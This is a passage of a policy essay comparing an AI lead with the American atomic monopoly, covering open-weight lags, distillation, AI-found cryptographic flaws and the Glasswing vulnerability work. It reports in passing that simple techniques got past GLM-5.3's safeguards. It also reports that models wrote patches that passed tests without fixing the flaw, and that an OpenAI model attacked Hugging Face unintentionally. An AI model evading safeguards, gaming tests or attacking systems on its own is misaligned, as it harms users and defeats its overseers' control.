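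The two governments have made some progress. In September they arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added few details.

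*Qiushi* recommended starting with less sensitive subjects and building trust through practical projects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. None of these would require either country to show the other how it trains its most advanced models.

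## Where a lead in AI resembles the atomic monopoly and where it does not

A lead in AI is useful for defence or as a bargaining chip only if it lasts long enough. The United States had 49 months between its first atomic test and the first Soviet one. The leads in AI that researchers measured in 2026 were much shorter.

### Months instead of years

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only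 because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days.

The 64-day lag is the fairer comparison with the 1940s. The first Soviet bomb roughly matched the one the Americans had tested about 1,500 days earlier, so the atomic lag was more than twenty times as long.

Other measurements give longer leads. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. For cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index.

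| What the comparison covers | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| General ability, average | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, British government tests | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, British government tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

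The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

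All these measurements leave out models that a company has trained but not released. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The atomic monopoly had a similar hidden period, but it lasted only the three weeks between Trinity and Hiroshima. In AI, such a period could add months to the lead, and outsiders cannot tell how many.

No single company has anything like the American position of 1945. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, with Google close behind. The American monopoly ended in August 1949 when one more government got the bomb, whereas when an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of skill, anyone with enough computing power can use it, and AISI notes that the developer can never withdraw it.

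A short lead might still be powerful. People debating AI online have disagreed for years about whether even the four-year atomic lead was decisive. Some think the United States could have kept the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb and chose not to. Others answer that it had too few bombs, that its bombers were too easy to shoot down, and that the lead would have become decisive only after about ten years. Another person objected that nobody could have planned around a four-year lead, because nobody in 1945 knew it would last that long. The Harmon Report supports those who doubt the lead was decisive, at least for the spring of 1949.

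The United States could not make bombs in quantity until years after it had a working design, but an AI developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as training ends. A three-month lead in AI might therefore be worth more than three months of the atomic monopoly, at least for work that needs only more copies of the model.

### Companies as the holders

Private companies did much of the work on the bomb, including DuPont, which built and ran Hanford. But the government owned the plants and everything they produced, and only the president could order an attack. Today AI developers own their models and decide who may use them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of skill in cybersecurity. The company planned to release the model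 widely but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Groves had to justify his spending to Congress, but he had no customers. When OpenAI made this plan, it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

Three months later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies warned that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA protects the American government's communications and intercepts those of foreigners. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Both had reported the weaknesses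 to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The official warnings were hard to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while the joint notice found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but difficult to exploit. Outsiders cannot check this because neither the companies nor the agencies have named an affected algorithm.

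The American government learned from two companies about weaknesses that may affect the secrets of many countries. In 1946, by contrast, Congress put atomic knowledge under a public commission and restricted its release by law. The difference may be smaller in practice than in law, because the companies coordinated the timing of their disclosure with officials. A foreign government would probably care less about who made the discovery than that the NSA now has it. The NSA could use the findings to repair American systems or to read other people's messages, and it has no obvious way to prove that it is doing only the first.

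With their statement, the companies also revealed to every rival laboratory that AI can find such weaknesses, just as Hiroshima had shown every physicist that a bomb could work. They narrowed the search, too, by saying that the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses, though they could hardly have warned people to switch to those standards without saying so. Since two companies made their discoveries separately within a few months, a third might well do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to expect this, because they have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

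### How a lead in AI leaks

A rival can learn from an AI model just by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill, and its developer does not have to work out how the stronger one was able to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this openly in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to train small models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics. OpenAI said the same month that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models.

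Customers who can question an AI model can use its answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. The United States did not face this risk because it never sold access to its bombs, but an AI company cannot earn money from a model without letting strangers question it. The company can close suspicious accounts, but a customer who is copying the model may ask much the same questions as one who isn't. Distillation seldom makes the copy better than the original, and it does not work on a model that the developer keeps to itself. A company can protect its lead by not selling its best model, but then it gives up the income that pays for the next one.

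Spies could do more damage to an AI lead than they did to the atomic one. Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the bomb, but this probably saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because the Soviets still had to make the plutonium. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, are a computer file. Someone who stole them would have the finished model and could immediately run as many copies as their chips allowed.

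Published research also leaks information, and some of that leakage is hard to avoid. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details. By December it had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, and it kept those details secret.

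Software fixes also reveal information. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 study such fixes. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Soviet readers had compared the two editions of the Smyth Report in much the same way.

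### Whether the lead can defend

The atomic bomb could protect the United States only by threatening someone else. AI can also find a flaw in a program and help to repair it, and the repair keeps protecting people after the lead ends. The best test of this so far is Project Glasswing, which has given defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview since April 2026. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) puts the head start at about five months, after which GLM-5.3 gave anyone similar capabilities. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

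Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the counts after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries:

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
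| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Total | 5,276 |

About 4 percent of the flaws were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost fifty years to fix the rest.

That result looks worse than the reality, partly because of how Anthropic keeps its records. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German trade site, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's separate dashboard, which counts flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered the report. The dashboard lists 629, about 12 percent of those reported. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on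 software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement for its own product.

Even 12 percent is a small share after seven months. The main shortage is people to check what the models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which leaves the checking to volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 Anthropic reports by early November, of which they rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws.

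AI could in principle write the repairs too. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models of mid-2026 on repairing six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and sometimes they added code that passed the tests but did not fix the cause of the problem. Newer models are better at programming, and six flaws are a small sample, but the experiment helps explain why maintainers want a skilled person to look at each repair.

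In 1947 the United States had bombs but lacked the teams to assemble them and the aircraft to carry them. Glasswing has a similar problem, because finding another thousand flaws protects nobody if maintainers are already behind on fixes. A company that expects a five-month lead could pay for maintainers and reviewers before the lead begins.

VulnCheck doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic suggested. It counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers were known to have used only two. Most of the flaws may have been minor, or attackers may have had easier ways in. The remaining flaws may still be dangerous, because capable open-weight models had been available for only a couple of months. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned in an open letter that defenders had a "limited window", which Axios' *OpenAI,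 Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes as a matter of months.

A rival will not see this work as purely defensive, because anyone who knows about a flaw can use it to attack until a repair reaches users. Anthropic knows of several thousand flaws. A leader could make its intentions easier to believe by repairing foreign software as quickly as its own. Open-source repairs already do this in part, because people in every country run the same code.

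Defence may fare better in cryptography than in ordinary software, because replacement algorithms already exist. In July, Willison (2026) quoted a cryptographer who called this the perfect time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already moving to new algorithms. If AI breaks a weak candidate algorithm now, nobody has to replace it later. But the argument fails if AI goes on to break the new algorithms too.

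### What outsiders can see

American analysts in the 1940s had to estimate Soviet progress from shipments of calcium and old geological surveys. Measuring a rival's AI is much easier once the rival has released it, because outsiders can then test it without the rival government's permission or a spy in the company. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, and Fasano and colleagues published theirs twelve days later.

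Measuring a model that a rival keeps private is much harder. Radioactive dust over the Pacific revealed the Soviet test, but a finished training run leaves no airborne trace. Data centres are large and use a great deal of power, but from outside, one that trains a dangerous model can look like one that answers customers' questions. For example, two companies say they kept the cryptographic discoveries from the public for some time, and other governments presumably still do not know exactly when the discoveries began.

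This combination could badly mislead a government that judges its rival by released models. It may think the two sides are three months apart when the real gap is much larger, or believe it is ahead when it is behind. Inspectors could settle the question, but inspection has the same drawback as in 1946, when the Soviet Union feared what visitors would see. The drawback may be worse with AI, because an inspector who understood a new training method could describe it to a competitor in an afternoon, whereas one who saw a bomb plant could report its location but not take the plant away.

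### Whether the advantage levels off

Additional atomic bombs became less valuable as the American arsenal grew. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand, far more than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union did not need to match that number to make attacking it extremely dangerous. The value of a lead in AI would level off in the same way if, beyond some point, a better model added little to its owner's security.

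Raschka's measurements do not show other developers falling further behind the leaders in AI. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and the last two Kimi models were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI's estimates of the lag fell between 2025 and 2026. Many people expect the lag to grow because a developer with better AI can use it to build still better AI, but these measurements do not show that happening so far.

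Even if the lag in days stays steady, the gap in ability can grow. If models start improving twice as fast, a rival that stays three months behind is missing twice as much progress. These numbers again cover only public models, while the effect of AI on AI research would appear first inside the companies. AISI also cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump in cyber skills that closed models made in April 2026. Judging by Barry's measurement, GLM-5.3 roughly reproduced that jump within half a year.

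Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, describes the result as perpetual catch-up. Closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, and each task becomes much cheaper once an open-weight model can do it too. If that continues, a lead in AI will be a series of short monopolies on particular abilities. The holder would have a few months to use each one and would have to decide each time what to share.

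Whether a lead in AI is decisive depends on the task. A hospital that has patched its software against last year's attacks has little to fear from a rival's old model. But a group that wants to design a biological weapon only needs a model that is good enough, even if a better one exists.

### A system its holder may not be able to trust

An atomic bomb could go off by accident or be stolen, but Truman's officials did not have to worry that it would act on its own. The holder of an advanced AI system has less assurance of this. OpenAI did not intend its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company conceded in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack.

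A developer that wants to defend the world's software by searching it for flaws needs a model that is excellent at breaking into computers, and must let it work on a large scale. If the model is misaligned, the same skills make it more dangerous, including to the developer that holds the lead.

Finding out whether a model is trustworthy takes time, which uses up the lead. The United States dropped its first bomb on Japan three weeks after Trinity, and the Hiroshima design had never been fully tested. A careful AI developer might spend more than three weeks on checks, and with a lead of 64 days it could lose most of its advantage before using the model, while a careless developer would begin at once. The Americans did not face this pressure in the 1940s, when they could store their bombs for years without becoming less sure of what the bombs would do.

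Stalin feared what the United States might deliberately do with the bomb, while Chinese leaders have to consider both what an American company intends to do with its AI and whether it might lose control of it. The risk of losing control could make them more willing to attack a leading project. It could also give the two countries a reason to cooperate, because each would be safer if the other's models were reliably aligned. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no comparable interest in helping Americans make better bombs.

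### The argument over the analogy

Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray, but she accepts one. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power when the head of an AI company decides to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make that decision.

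She also describes where the comparison fails. A nuclear weapon does its damage directly, within about half an hour of the order, while a released model does harm later, through what many users choose to do with it. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear analogy, which finds "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of a general and improvable technology.

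This is a strong objection to treating every AI model as a kind of bomb. It applies well to GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and modify. It applies less well to Mythos Preview in its first months, or to the cryptographic findings, because there a few people held a dangerous capability and chose who else could have it. Byrnes and Bush would have recognised that problem. The atomic monopoly is therefore a better guide to what a company should do before it releases something than to what happens afterwards.

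People who find the nuclear analogy useful usually have a later period in mind. Gibbons cites RAND, which has published work on how lessons from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 could apply to AI, and others who want a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspected civilian nuclear plants since the late 1950s. Their case has some force, because the treaty and the agency have lasted for decades and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. For much of its history, the agency mainly checked plants and materials that governments had declared, which is close to what the Soviet Union offered in 1947 and the American side dismissed as inadequate.

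The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency do not show that a leader would accept limits on itself. The treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and the agency's inspectors do not count American or Russian warheads. A similar system for AI might stop dangerous models from spreading to more countries but leave the United States and China free to race each other.
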